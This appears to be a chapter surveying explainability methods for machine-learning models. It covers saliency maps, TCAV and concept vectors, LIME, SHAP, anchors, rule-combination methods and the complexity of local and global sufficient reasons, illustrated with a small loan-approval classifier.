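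The set of features a model uses is true of the whole model but explains very little of it. Someone who learns that the bank uses income, defaults and guarantors, and ignores employment, could rule out one kind of bias but could not tell whether having a guarantor helps or hurts a loan application.

Bassan and colleagues also compare how hard the two kinds of reason are to compute. They follow earlier work that treats a model as interpretable if a computer can find an explanation of it efficiently. Assuming that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than to check), the answer depends on the type of model:

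| Model | Smallest local sufficient reason | Smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| linear model | easy | hard |
| decision tree | hard | easy |
| neural network | harder than global | easier than local |

To explain one decision of a linear model, an algorithm can sort the features by how strongly they support the output, then keep adding the strongest ones until the rest can't reverse the output. To check whether a feature *ever* matters, it may have to search for a combination of the other features that falls just short of the threshold, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. In a decision tree, an algorithm can quickly check whether a feature ever matters, but finding the smallest set of features that guarantees one decision may require searching a huge number of candidates.

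This supports Molnar's remark, which Bassan and colleagues cite, that the weights of a linear model may help to interpret single decisions but not the model's overall behaviour. It also shows that explaining one decision is not always easier than explaining the whole model. However, these results concern how hard explanations are to compute. A person may find three reasons for one decision easier to understand than a list of 40 features that the model sometimes uses, even if the list was easier to compute.

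### Saliency maps

For images, the most common local explanations are *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a class. The simplest kind uses the derivative

*∂hₖ(x) ÷ ∂xₐᵦ*

where *hₖ(x)* is the network's score for class *k* on picture *x*, and *xₐᵦ* is the pixel at position (a, b). If the derivative is large, a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

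Kim and colleagues point out two limitations of saliency maps. Each map concerns one picture, so anyone who wants to know how a network recognises cats has to look through many maps and generalise by eye. Users also cannot choose which concepts the maps test. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, users still don't know how much ears matter to the class "cat". Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that networks with random parameters can produce maps similar to those of trained networks. If so, a convincing map may reflect the picture more than anything the network has learned.

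### How TCAV works

Kim and colleagues proposed a global method, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user chooses. It works on a network that is already trained, and the concept does not have to be one of the network's labels or inputs. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures for comparison.
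2. Run both sets through the network and record the values of the neurons in one layer, called *activations*. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones in that space. The arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*, *v*.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved a tiny distance in the direction of *v*.
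5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The fourth step uses a *directional derivative*. Let *f(x)* be the layer's activations for picture *x*, and let *h* be the rest of the network, which turns activations into a zebra score. The sensitivity of the picture to stripes is

*S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] ÷ ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v*

Here the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each neuron. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the gradient is (3, −1) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). Then *S* = 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score.

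The fifth step gives the TCAV score:

*TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (all zebra pictures)*

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so a high score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of a widely used network, "dotted" received a high score for zebras but failed the test.

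### What a score of 0.8 means

If five zebra pictures have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.8, because four of the five are positive. But stripes lower the zebra score for the third picture, so the claim that they raise it is false there. This would be true even if all 500 runs gave the same five numbers and the result were highly significant, because the test checks whether the score is stable, not whether the claim applies to every picture.

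The score also doesn't measure the size of the sensitivities. If the third were −3 instead of −0.3, the average sensitivity would fall from 0.24 to −0.3, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that includes size, but they preferred the simple share because it is easy to interpret.

TCAV is therefore global in the sense that its explanations hold for most of a class. Guidotti and colleagues use "global" to mean explaining the model's whole logic, which TCAV does not do. A user who knows the scores for stripes, dots and zigzags does not know how the network combines these concepts, or what it does with concepts that nobody tested.

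Even this partial knowledge can be valuable for detecting bias, which is one of the reasons Doshi-Velez and Kim gave for wanting global interpretability. Kim and colleagues tested two popular image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found, reassuringly, that "red" was important to fire engines, but also that "female" mattered to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to find that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. Earlier researchers had noticed that one network's idea of a dumbbell included the arm holding it, and Kim and colleagues used TCAV to quantify this.

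### An experiment with captions

To check whether TCAV gives the right answer, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose predictions they could already roughly explain. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object. In others, they replaced some of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of random captions, and tested them on pictures without captions. A network that had relied on the captions rather than the objects should do badly on this test.

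For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and TCAV gave the object a high score each time. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the object rose too. This is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two very different concepts a network uses. It is weaker evidence that TCAV can distinguish concepts that often occur together, such as stripes and savannah.

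Kim and colleagues then gave saliency maps from the same networks to 50 people recruited online. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of map. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. People correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not.

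This was a hard test for saliency maps, because people had to answer a global question from four local explanations. Participants did not see TCAV scores, so the study does not show that people would understand the scores better. Presumably they could have compared two scores easily, but interpreting them correctly is harder, as the third zebra shows.

### A test on eye disease

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, so these signs served as concepts. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one.

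For grade 1, the network's scores partly conflicted with the doctors' views. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score, which may help explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

A local explanation would not have revealed this as directly, because one misgraded photograph could be an accident. The score described a pattern in the network's sensitivity, but the idea that the pattern was a mistake came from a doctor. The researchers consulted only that one doctor and did not test whether giving the sign less weight would have fixed the errors.

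### What a concept vector represents

TCAV assumes that a vector made from pictures of striped things represents stripes. Kim and colleagues checked this by sorting other pictures by how closely their activations matched a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the CEO pictures. This result is sensible, but it also shows that a vector can represent more than the concept it is named after.

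In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes, so that they knew which concepts determined each class. In one dataset, every red shape was a triangle, but triangles could also be other colours. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles of any colour. "Red" still got a high TCAV score, because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors *entangled*.

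They thought it unlikely that the network used colour, since it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures. This result is not quite proof, because a network could give redness a little weight and still be right every time. Either way, a user who saw the score would greatly overestimate the importance of red. The same error could matter more in a bias audit, where a high score for "female" may come from another feature that the pictures of women share.

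The choice of layer also affects the result. In the artificial data, "cross" had a positive influence on one class when tested at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistent the direction of influence was across layers, from 0 (evenly split between positive and negative) to 1 (all the same). The average was 0.84 for the artificial data and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, but 23% and 14% of the individual results were at or below 0.5. They also proved that two layers can have fully equivalent vectors for a concept only if the part of the network between them has a special mathematical form, which real networks are unlikely to have, so tests at different layers use slightly different versions of the concept.

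A vector can also depend on position. Nicolson and colleagues obtained a vector for "stripes on the left" by using examples that had stripes only on the left. They used such vectors to check whether a network treats the two sides of a picture differently.

Finally, the vector's meaning depends partly on the comparison pictures. In a test on skin cancer, linear classifiers trained to separate pictures showing a medical sign from random pictures were right only 50–65% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used comparison pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign. It was 80–90% for distractions such as a ruler in the photograph. The comparison pictures therefore act somewhat like Miller's foil, because a concept vector for stripes represents stripes *rather than* whatever those pictures show.

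Nicolson and colleagues think people can keep using TCAV, but they recommend testing several layers, checking whether vectors for related concepts are similar, and looking at which parts of the picture a vector depends on. These checks would catch many errors, but they would make the method harder to use for the non-experts Kim and colleagues designed it for.

### Scores near zero

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variance of concept vectors computed from averages falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where *N* is the number of random examples. But *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that the TCAV score may not become more stable in the same way. If a concept has no real influence on a picture, the sensitivity is close to zero and tiny errors decide its sign. The sign therefore remains random even as more data shrinks the errors.

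They propose replacing each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In the version they consider best founded, the score is the average, over all pictures in the class, of

*Φ(S(x) ÷ τ(x))*

where *τ(x)* is the standard error of the sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Under their assumptions, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Suppose that the standard error is 0.1 for all five zebras:

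| Sensitivity | Vote in TCAV | Graded vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The second zebra now counts for less because its sensitivity could easily be an error. Schnoor and colleagues also advise against the common practice of splitting the examples into batches and averaging the scores, since one vector made from all the examples is more precise. Their method makes TCAV scores more reproducible, but the score is still an average across the zebras, so it doesn't show that the third one is an exception.

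### Concepts in language models

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) applies concept vectors to language models on a much larger scale, with vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites that matter to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. A language model wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories, so it needs no linear classifier. The researchers regard each vector as representing the pair rather than a single concept, which agrees with Nicolson and colleagues' finding about comparison pictures.

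Their results suggest caution about vectors made from few examples. Vectors made from eight stories per side separated new stories well, ranking a story that expressed the concept above one that expressed its opposite 81–93% of the time. But two vectors made from different sets of this size pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.39–0.47 (1 means the same direction). The similarity was 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories and over 0.99 between two halves of the full set. Image networks may need fewer examples, but an accurate linear classifier is not enough to show that a concept vector is stable. This matters for TCAV because the sensitivity depends on the vector's exact direction.

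A vector that detects a concept also does not show that the model uses that concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes concept detection as testing whether a model's internal values retain information about the concept. A neural network that computes the loan classifier might retain length of employment in its first layer without using it in the decision. *AxBench* (2025) tests detection in language models by scoring each word or word fragment, taking the highest score in the text, and comparing it with the correct label. Simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders, which find features without anyone naming the concepts first.

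Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether their vectors had any effect by adding them to the models' activations while the models wrote answers. One model, asked to write a post about whether people can change their economic circumstances, normally gave an optimistic answer. With the "helplessness" vector added, it wrote that people born into poverty rarely escape it. Another language model rated the answers for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the best settings scored between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2. The vectors can therefore change what a model writes, but this does not show that the model relied on them in its ordinary answers.

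Other researchers use concepts to improve local explanations. *ConEx* (2026) automatically finds concepts for each class, computes a vector for each concept, and uses the vectors to make saliency maps. Each map still explains only one picture, but it can show where a named concept influenced the model's decision, so the reader has less to guess about what a bright patch means.

### Concepts that a decision needs

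TCAV measures sensitivity, and a concept can have a positive sensitivity for every input without being necessary to the output. A simple example is the single neuron from earlier, which approves an applicant if *high income − past default + 2 × guarantor* is at least 1. If we treat each feature as a concept and use this sum as the score, the sensitivities are just the weights, and they are the same for every applicant:

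| Feature | Sensitivity | TCAV score | Decisions it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | 2 | 1 | 12 of 16 |
| income | 1 | 1 | 4 of 16 |
| past default | −1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| employment | 0 | 0 | 0 of 16 |

Guarantor and income both get the highest possible TCAV score, although one matters to three times as many decisions as the other. Past default and employment both get 0, although employment has no effect. Guarantor scores 1 even for a class made up only of applicants like B, for whom a guarantor makes no difference to the decision. The score correctly reflects that having a guarantor raises the sum, but B's sum is already high enough without one.

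In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) remove concepts from a picture's activations and check whether the label changes. Their explanations are made of concepts instead of features. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the label when all the others are removed, and a contrastive reason is a minimal set whose removal changes the label. In their examples, "harbour" was enough to keep the label "ship" for some pictures, and "forest" was enough to keep the label "deer" for some. The second result suggests that the network may label a deer by its background.

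The researchers find these reasons for one picture at a time, then count how often each occurs in a group of pictures that the network treats alike, such as all the trucks it mistakes for cars. A single picture may have hundreds or thousands of reasons, but a few short ones applied to most of the pictures in a group. Users can also see which pictures a reason covers and which are exceptions, information that a TCAV score loses.

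The method depends on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that restoring a concept never turns the original label into a different one, which avoids the need to test every combination of up to 300 concepts. The researchers report evidence that this usually holds. The second is that removing one concept leaves the others unchanged. In practice, removing "forest" may also weaken "tree" or "green", so the label may change for a reason missing from the explanation.

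## Can explanations of single decisions be combined into an explanation of the model?

Canizales and colleagues explained one picture at a time and then counted how often each reason occurred. When a model is too complicated to explain all at once, many researchers similarly explain several decisions separately and then combine the results. How well this works depends on the form of the local explanations, because weights, contributions and rules combine in different ways.

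### LIME: a linear fit near one input

*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a decision by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs near one input. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the black box on them, and gives the most weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

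*Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)*

Here *f(z)* is the black box's output for the altered copy *z*, and *Ω(g)* is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. The weight of a copy is

*π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)*

where *D* is its distance from the original input *x*, and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For the loan classifier, we can use all 16 possible applicants instead of a random sample. Suppose that each changed feature divides an applicant's weight by four. The fits for B and C are then as follows, with positive numbers counting towards approval:

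| Feature | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| income | +0.64 (high) | −0.04 (low) |
| past default | +0.64 (no) | −0.04 (yes) |
| guarantor | −0.36 (no) | +0.96 (yes) |
| employment | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations are sensible, but they depend on *σ*. If *σ* is so large that all 16 applicants count equally, B and C get the same linear model, in which a guarantor adds 0.75, a high income adds 0.25 and a past default subtracts 0.25. The missing guarantor is then the largest item in B's explanation, although the bank approved B without one.

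Ribeiro and colleagues warned that an explanation can be faithful near one input but not elsewhere. They also warned that if the black box behaves irregularly even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it well.

### SHAP: contributions that add up to the output

LIME's weights do not have to add up to the black box's output. The fit above gives B a score of 0.90, although the classifier's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed *SHAP*, whose contributions always add up. It treats the features as a team and divides the output among them using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory. Let *v(S)* be the average output for inputs that share the applicant's values on the features in *S*. With *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

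*φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]*

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and *|S|* is the number of features in *S*.

In other words, we reveal the applicant's features one at a time, note how much the average output changes when we reveal feature *i*, and average that change over every possible order. To calculate the contribution of B's income, we can ignore employment, which never changes the output. The bank approves 10 of the 16 possible applicants, or 15/24. Revealing B's high income first raises the approval rate to 18/24, a change of 3/24. If we have already revealed the clean record, the rate rises from 18/24 to 24/24, a change of 6/24. If we have already revealed that B has no guarantor, it rises from 6/24 to 12/24, also a change of 6/24. If we have revealed both, it rises from 12/24 to 24/24, a change of 12/24. These three features have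 six possible orders, with income first in two and last in two, so its contribution in 24ths is (3 + 3 + 6 + 6 + 12 + 12) ÷ 6 = 7.

| In 24ths | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| average over all applicants | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| income | −2 | +7 | −1 |
| past default | −2 | +7 | −1 |
| guarantor | −11 | −5 | +11 |
| employment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 0 (refuse) | 24 (approve) | 24 (approve) |

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the output, and a feature missing from the input must contribute nothing. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its contribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values without the complexity penalty and with a particular formula for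 the weights *π(z)*.

These contributions compare an applicant with the average, so they don't show what would change the decision. B's missing guarantor contributes −5, but adding a guarantor would make no difference to B.

### Anchors: a rule with a stated range

Weights and contributions also leave the reader to guess which other inputs they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. LIME finds that "not" counts in favour of "This movie is not bad", and a reader may wrongly expect "not" to help in a sentence that contains "not good". An anchor is an if-then rule, so its conditions state where it applies. Its quality depends on two numbers:

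*precision = share of the inputs meeting the rule that get the same output as the original*

*coverage = share of all inputs that meet the rule*

An anchor must be true of the original input and have a precision above a chosen threshold (95% in the paper). Among the rules that qualify, the one with the highest coverage is best.

The algorithm builds a rule one condition at a time. For B, it starts with no conditions and a precision of 10 out of 16. "High income" and "no past default" each raise this to 6 out of 8, so it picks one of them. Adding the other raises the precision to 4 out of 4, and the anchor is *if high income and no past default, approve*, with a coverage of 25%. For C, "guarantor" is enough, with a coverage of 50%. A real black box has too many possible inputs to check them all, so the algorithm estimates precision from samples and takes more of them when two candidate rules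 are hard to tell apart.

Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a model made of 400 decision trees, trained on data from the American lender Lending Club. One anchor predicted a bad loan for anyone with a credit score of 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan for scores between 649 and 699 if the loan was between $5,400 and $10,000. They cautioned that these rules cover only part of the model's behaviour and borderline cases may need longer ones. In their user study, people predicted models' behaviour more accurately and with less effort from anchors than from linear explanations.

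### Picking representative cases

The simplest way to get from local explanations to the whole model is to show people a few well-chosen ones. The 2016 LIME paper does this with a method called *submodular pick*. It first scores the overall importance of each feature *j* as

*Iⱼ = √(Σ |wᵢⱼ|)*

where *wᵢⱼ* is the feature's LIME weight in case *i*. It then repeatedly adds the case that brings in the most important features not yet on show, until it reaches the number of cases the user is willing to read.

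Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by asking people with no training in machine learning to choose the better of two classifiers that separated Christian from atheist texts. The first correctly classified 94.0% of test posts from the newsgroups it had learned from, but only 57.3% of web pages, because it relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The second had learned from cleaned data and scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. People were good at identifying the second as better from the explanations of six documents, and did best when submodular pick had chosen the documents.

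In another experiment, 27 graduate students saw ten pictures that a deliberately bad classifier had labelled "wolf" or "husky" based on whether it detected snow. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The same students answered both times, so a second look may have helped a little. But the result shows that people can work out a general pattern from local explanations, at least when every decision has the same simple reason.

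Combining explanations is harder for the loan classifier because it has two reasons for approval. In the LIME table, the explanations for B and C both give some weight to income, default and guarantor. Once submodular pick has chosen B, all three features are covered, so C adds nothing. A reader who sees only cases like B may conclude that everyone needs a high income and a clean record. If we cap each explanation at two features, B's contains income and default, C's contains the guarantor and one other, and the method picks both. Whether the reader learns about the second reason for approval therefore depends on how many features each explanation shows.

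### Averaging contributions

Another option is to average each feature's contributions over many people. Suppose half of the approved applicants are like B and half are like C. The average SHAP contribution of income is (7 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3. For default it is also 3, and for the guarantor it is (−5 + 11) ÷ 2 = 3.

Each local explanation is correct, but the average is misleading. It suggests that approved applicants owe their loans equally to all three features, but B qualified by income and a clean record, and C by a guarantor alone. Averaging the absolute values gives 4, 4 and 8, which makes the guarantor look twice as important as income, although B didn't need one. Both averages hide which contributions occur together. A chart with one point per applicant would show this, because B and C would fall in separate clusters.

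*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) questions whether many local explanations can be combined without contradicting each other. It proposes learning a separate global explanation, with one curve for each feature, to use alongside the local ones. This avoids the averaging, but the underlying difficulty remains. For the loan classifier, the best such explanation is the linear model that LIME produces when it weights all 16 applicants equally, and it gives B a score of 0.5, halfway between refusal and approval.

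### Merging local rules

Rules work better for B and C. If we join their two anchors with "or", we get the complete approval formula. This is possible because each rule keeps its conditions together and applies only where they hold, so B's rule does not apply to C.

A real model may produce hundreds of local rules, many nearly identical. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes grouping similar rules from the bottom up and choosing the collection that best balances fidelity against the number and size of the rules. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes a later method, GLocalX, that also combines similar explanations in stages. But merging rules can introduce errors. For example, if *if high income and no past default, approve* and *if high income and guarantor, approve* are merged by keeping only the shared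 condition, the result is *if high income, approve*, which is wrong for two of the eight applicants it covers.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects explanations instead of merging them. It starts with hundreds of simple local models and keeps a few, chosen so that, for as many inputs as possible, at least one of them closely matches the black box's output. On many problems, as few as five local models imitated the black box well. The method also works for models that predict numbers, whereas GLocalX handles only rules for classifiers.

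This measure of success is lenient for a yes/no classifier, because an input counts as explained if *any* of the selected models fits it. The two models "always approve" and "always refuse" would together cover all 16 loan applicants, since every applicant is either approved or refused. Someone with five local models also needs to know which one to use for a new applicant, which they can tell from an anchor's conditions but not from a set of weights.

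### Total rules and rules per person

Even a complete set of rules can be large while only a few of them apply to any one person. In *Rule Generation for Classification*, Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues (2021) measure global interpretability by the total number of rules and local interpretability by the average number that apply to one person. They criticize other researchers for usually considering only the total, although a rejected loan applicant might want an individual explanation.

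They compared several models on 395,492 Lending Club loans. The four below were all about 99% accurate. RUG is their own method, which learns short rules and gives each a weighted vote. AdaBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees:

| Model | Total rules | Conditions per rule | Rules per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree | 1,084 | 14.79 on average | 1 |
| RUG | 37 | 2 | 6.67 |
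| AdaBoost | 500 | 1 | 250 |
| random forest | 506,181 | up to 15 | 200 |

The decision tree has nearly 30 times as many rules as RUG, but only one of them applies to each borrower. An auditor who wants to read the whole model would prefer RUG. The choice is less clear for a borrower, because the tree's single rule of about 15 conditions is roughly as long as RUG's seven rules of two conditions each, and with RUG the borrower also has to add up the rules' weights.

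Rules per person can be a poor measure even of local interpretability. The loan classifier's two approval rules apply a total of 12 times across the 10 approved applicants, or 1.2 rules per person. The version with a separate four-condition rule for each approved applicant scores a perfect 1, although its rules are longer and mention employment, which has no effect on the decision.

### The duality between local and global reasons

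Bassan and colleagues (2024) define the global explanation directly and then prove how it relates to the local ones. Their global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. The only minimal one for the loan classifier is {income, default, guarantor}. They prove that a global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason for every input. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest hitting set of the local contrastive reasons pooled over all inputs.

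A's minimal contrastive reasons are {guarantor} and {income, default}. If A were the only applicant, {guarantor, income} would be enough, because it contains at least one feature from each reason. B's minimal contrastive reasons are {income} and {default}, so a set that covers both applicants must contain all three features.

The same idea explains why there is only one minimal global sufficient reason. If changing several features together reverses a decision, we can change them one at a time until the output flips. For an applicant with the features as they stood just before the flip, changing one feature is enough to reverse the decision. For example, the bank still refuses A after we raise A's income, but removing the default then reverses the decision. So every contrastive reason contains a feature that can reverse some applicant's decision on its own. A global sufficient reason must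 include all such features, and they are enough, because no decision can be reversed without changing at least one of them.

The paper's illustration conflicts with this. In it, the pooled contrastive reasons are assumed to be {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and the smallest global sufficient reason is given as {2, 4}. But {1, 4} is the same size and also includes a feature from each set, so the smallest reason would not be unique. No classifier can have this pool, because the pool for any real classifier includes reasons that consist of a single feature.

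The duality also works in the other direction. A *global contrastive reason* is a set of features that we can change to reverse any decision, and it must include at least one feature from every local sufficient reason. The loan classifier has two minimal global contrastive reasons, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, default}. We could reverse any of the 16 decisions by changing only the person's guarantor and income.

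These sets combine local reasons without contradiction, but they omit the feature values. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) instead defines a global sufficient reason as a formula that guarantees a particular class. Under this definition, "has a guarantor" and "high income and no past default" are each global sufficient reasons for approval. This is much closer to what a reader would expect from an explanation, and it makes a perfectly precise anchor a global reason as well as a local one.

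### How hard are explanations to compute?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. One type is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first type. They studied only local questions, and Bassan and colleagues added global ones:

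| Task | Linear: local | Linear: global | Tree: local | Tree: global | Network: local | Network: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check whether a set is sufficient | P | coNP | P | P | coNP | coNP |
| find the smallest sufficient set | P | coNP | NP | P | Σ₂ | coNP |
| check whether a feature is redundant | coNP | coNP | coNP | P | Π₂ | coNP |
| check whether a feature is necessary | P | P | P | P | P | coNP |
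| count the inputs that keep the output | #P | #P | P | P | #P | #P |

*P* means the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. The other entries mean the task is among the hardest in the class named. For *NP*, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, and for *coNP* a proof that it is no, but nobody knows a fast way to find the answer. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ and Π₂ are even harder, and that #P, which involves counting solutions, is harder than those.

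Linear models are harder to explain globally because an algorithm has to check whether a feature ever matters. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least 10 points, and one feature is worth 1 point. This feature matters only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 9. If the others are worth 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 points, the feature matters because 4 + 5 = 9. For long lists of large numbers, this is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues used it to prove their result.

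For a decision tree, an algorithm that drops unnecessary features one by one may end at a local reason that is not the smallest. There is only one minimal global reason, so the algorithm can drop features in any order and still find it. Each step is also quick to check. A set of features fails if two endpoints with different outputs are compatible with the same values of those features, and a tree with 1,000 endpoints has only about 500,000 pairs to compare.

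For a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is hard. Finding the smallest global reason takes one check per feature, while finding the smallest local one may require checking a huge number of sets of features. Necessity, by contrast, is easier to test for a single decision. We can change the feature and run the network again, whereas for global necessity we have to determine whether this works for every possible input.

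All these separations between easy and hard tasks assume that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The claim that a network's smallest local reason is harder to find than its global one needs a stronger assumption, that Σ₂ is strictly harder than coNP. The results also describe the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to explain.

The difficulty of computing SHAP contributions can depend on whether one explains the model's score or the decision based on it. For the score of a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a one-line formula for each feature's contribution: its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists the task as #P-complete for linear models when the output explained is the yes-or-no decision that comes from comparing the score with a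 threshold.

That 2025 paper is mainly about ensembles, in which several models vote. An ensemble of just two linear models is already hard to explain, but several types of explanation can still be computed efficiently for an ensemble of a few decision trees. Making the trees smaller does not help if there are still many of them. A bank that wants guaranteed explanations from an ensemble should therefore reduce the number of trees before reducing their size.

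### Allowing some exceptions

A single unusual input is enough to put a feature into the global sufficient reason, so in practice the reason may include nearly every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a version that allows exceptions. A set *S* qualifies if

*average over x of P(f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S) ≥ δ*

For the loan classifier, this average is the chance that two applicants who match on the features in *S* get the same decision:

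| Features that match | Chance of the same decision |
|---|---|
| none | 53% |
| income (or default) | 56% |
| income and default | 62.5% |
| guarantor | 81% |
| guarantor and income (or guarantor and default) | 87.5% |
| all three | 100% |

If δ is 80%, the guarantor alone is a global reason. If δ is 85%, there are two minimal reasons, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, default}, so the explanation is no longer unique. The paper proves that the number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features.

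Adding a feature never lowers the averages in the table, but it can lower the probability for a single decision. If we know nothing about another applicant, the chance that they get the same decision as B is 62.5%, but if we know only that they also have no guarantor, it is 25%. This difference makes the global version easier to compute. An algorithm can start with all the features and remove them one at a time until it can't remove any of those left. In the global version, removing several at once would not work either, but for a single decision it might.

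As a result, if the average covers only the records in a fixed dataset, a computer can find a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Finding a minimal local reason is still NP-hard for neural networks, even with this restriction. But the restriction also means that a feature can qualify as a global reason even if the model ignores it. Suppose that every loan record has a different application number. Each record then matches only itself, so the application number alone qualifies as a global reason with δ at 100%.

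Measuring the length of an explanation instead of its computing time gives the more intuitive result that local explanations are easier. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that, for a given length, the average error of local explanations is no greater than the error of a global one. The length needed for a global explanation can also grow exponentially with the number of features. A global explanation may therefore be quick to compute but long.

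### Quick to compute but hard to read

Barceló and colleagues did not claim that their notion was definitive. It leaves out human understanding, and its ranking of models depends on the question asked. Linear models are more interpretable than decision trees if one wants to find the smallest sufficient reason, but less interpretable if one wants to count the inputs that keep the same output. The notion supports some common beliefs, including that networks with fewer layers are easier to explain. For example, under certain assumptions, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

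The definition also compares types of model, not individual models. Neural networks are a type that is hard to answer questions about, but if one computes the loan classifier, a computer can answer any question about its decisions by trying all 16 possible applicants. So the bank cannot use the definition to find out whether its own model is interpretable.

An explanation that a computer finds quickly may be useless to a person. Computers can easily do most of the tasks in the table on decision trees, but the Lending Club tree has 1,084 rules. A computer might need days to find the smallest sufficient reason for a network's decision, even if that reason is as short as "guarantor".

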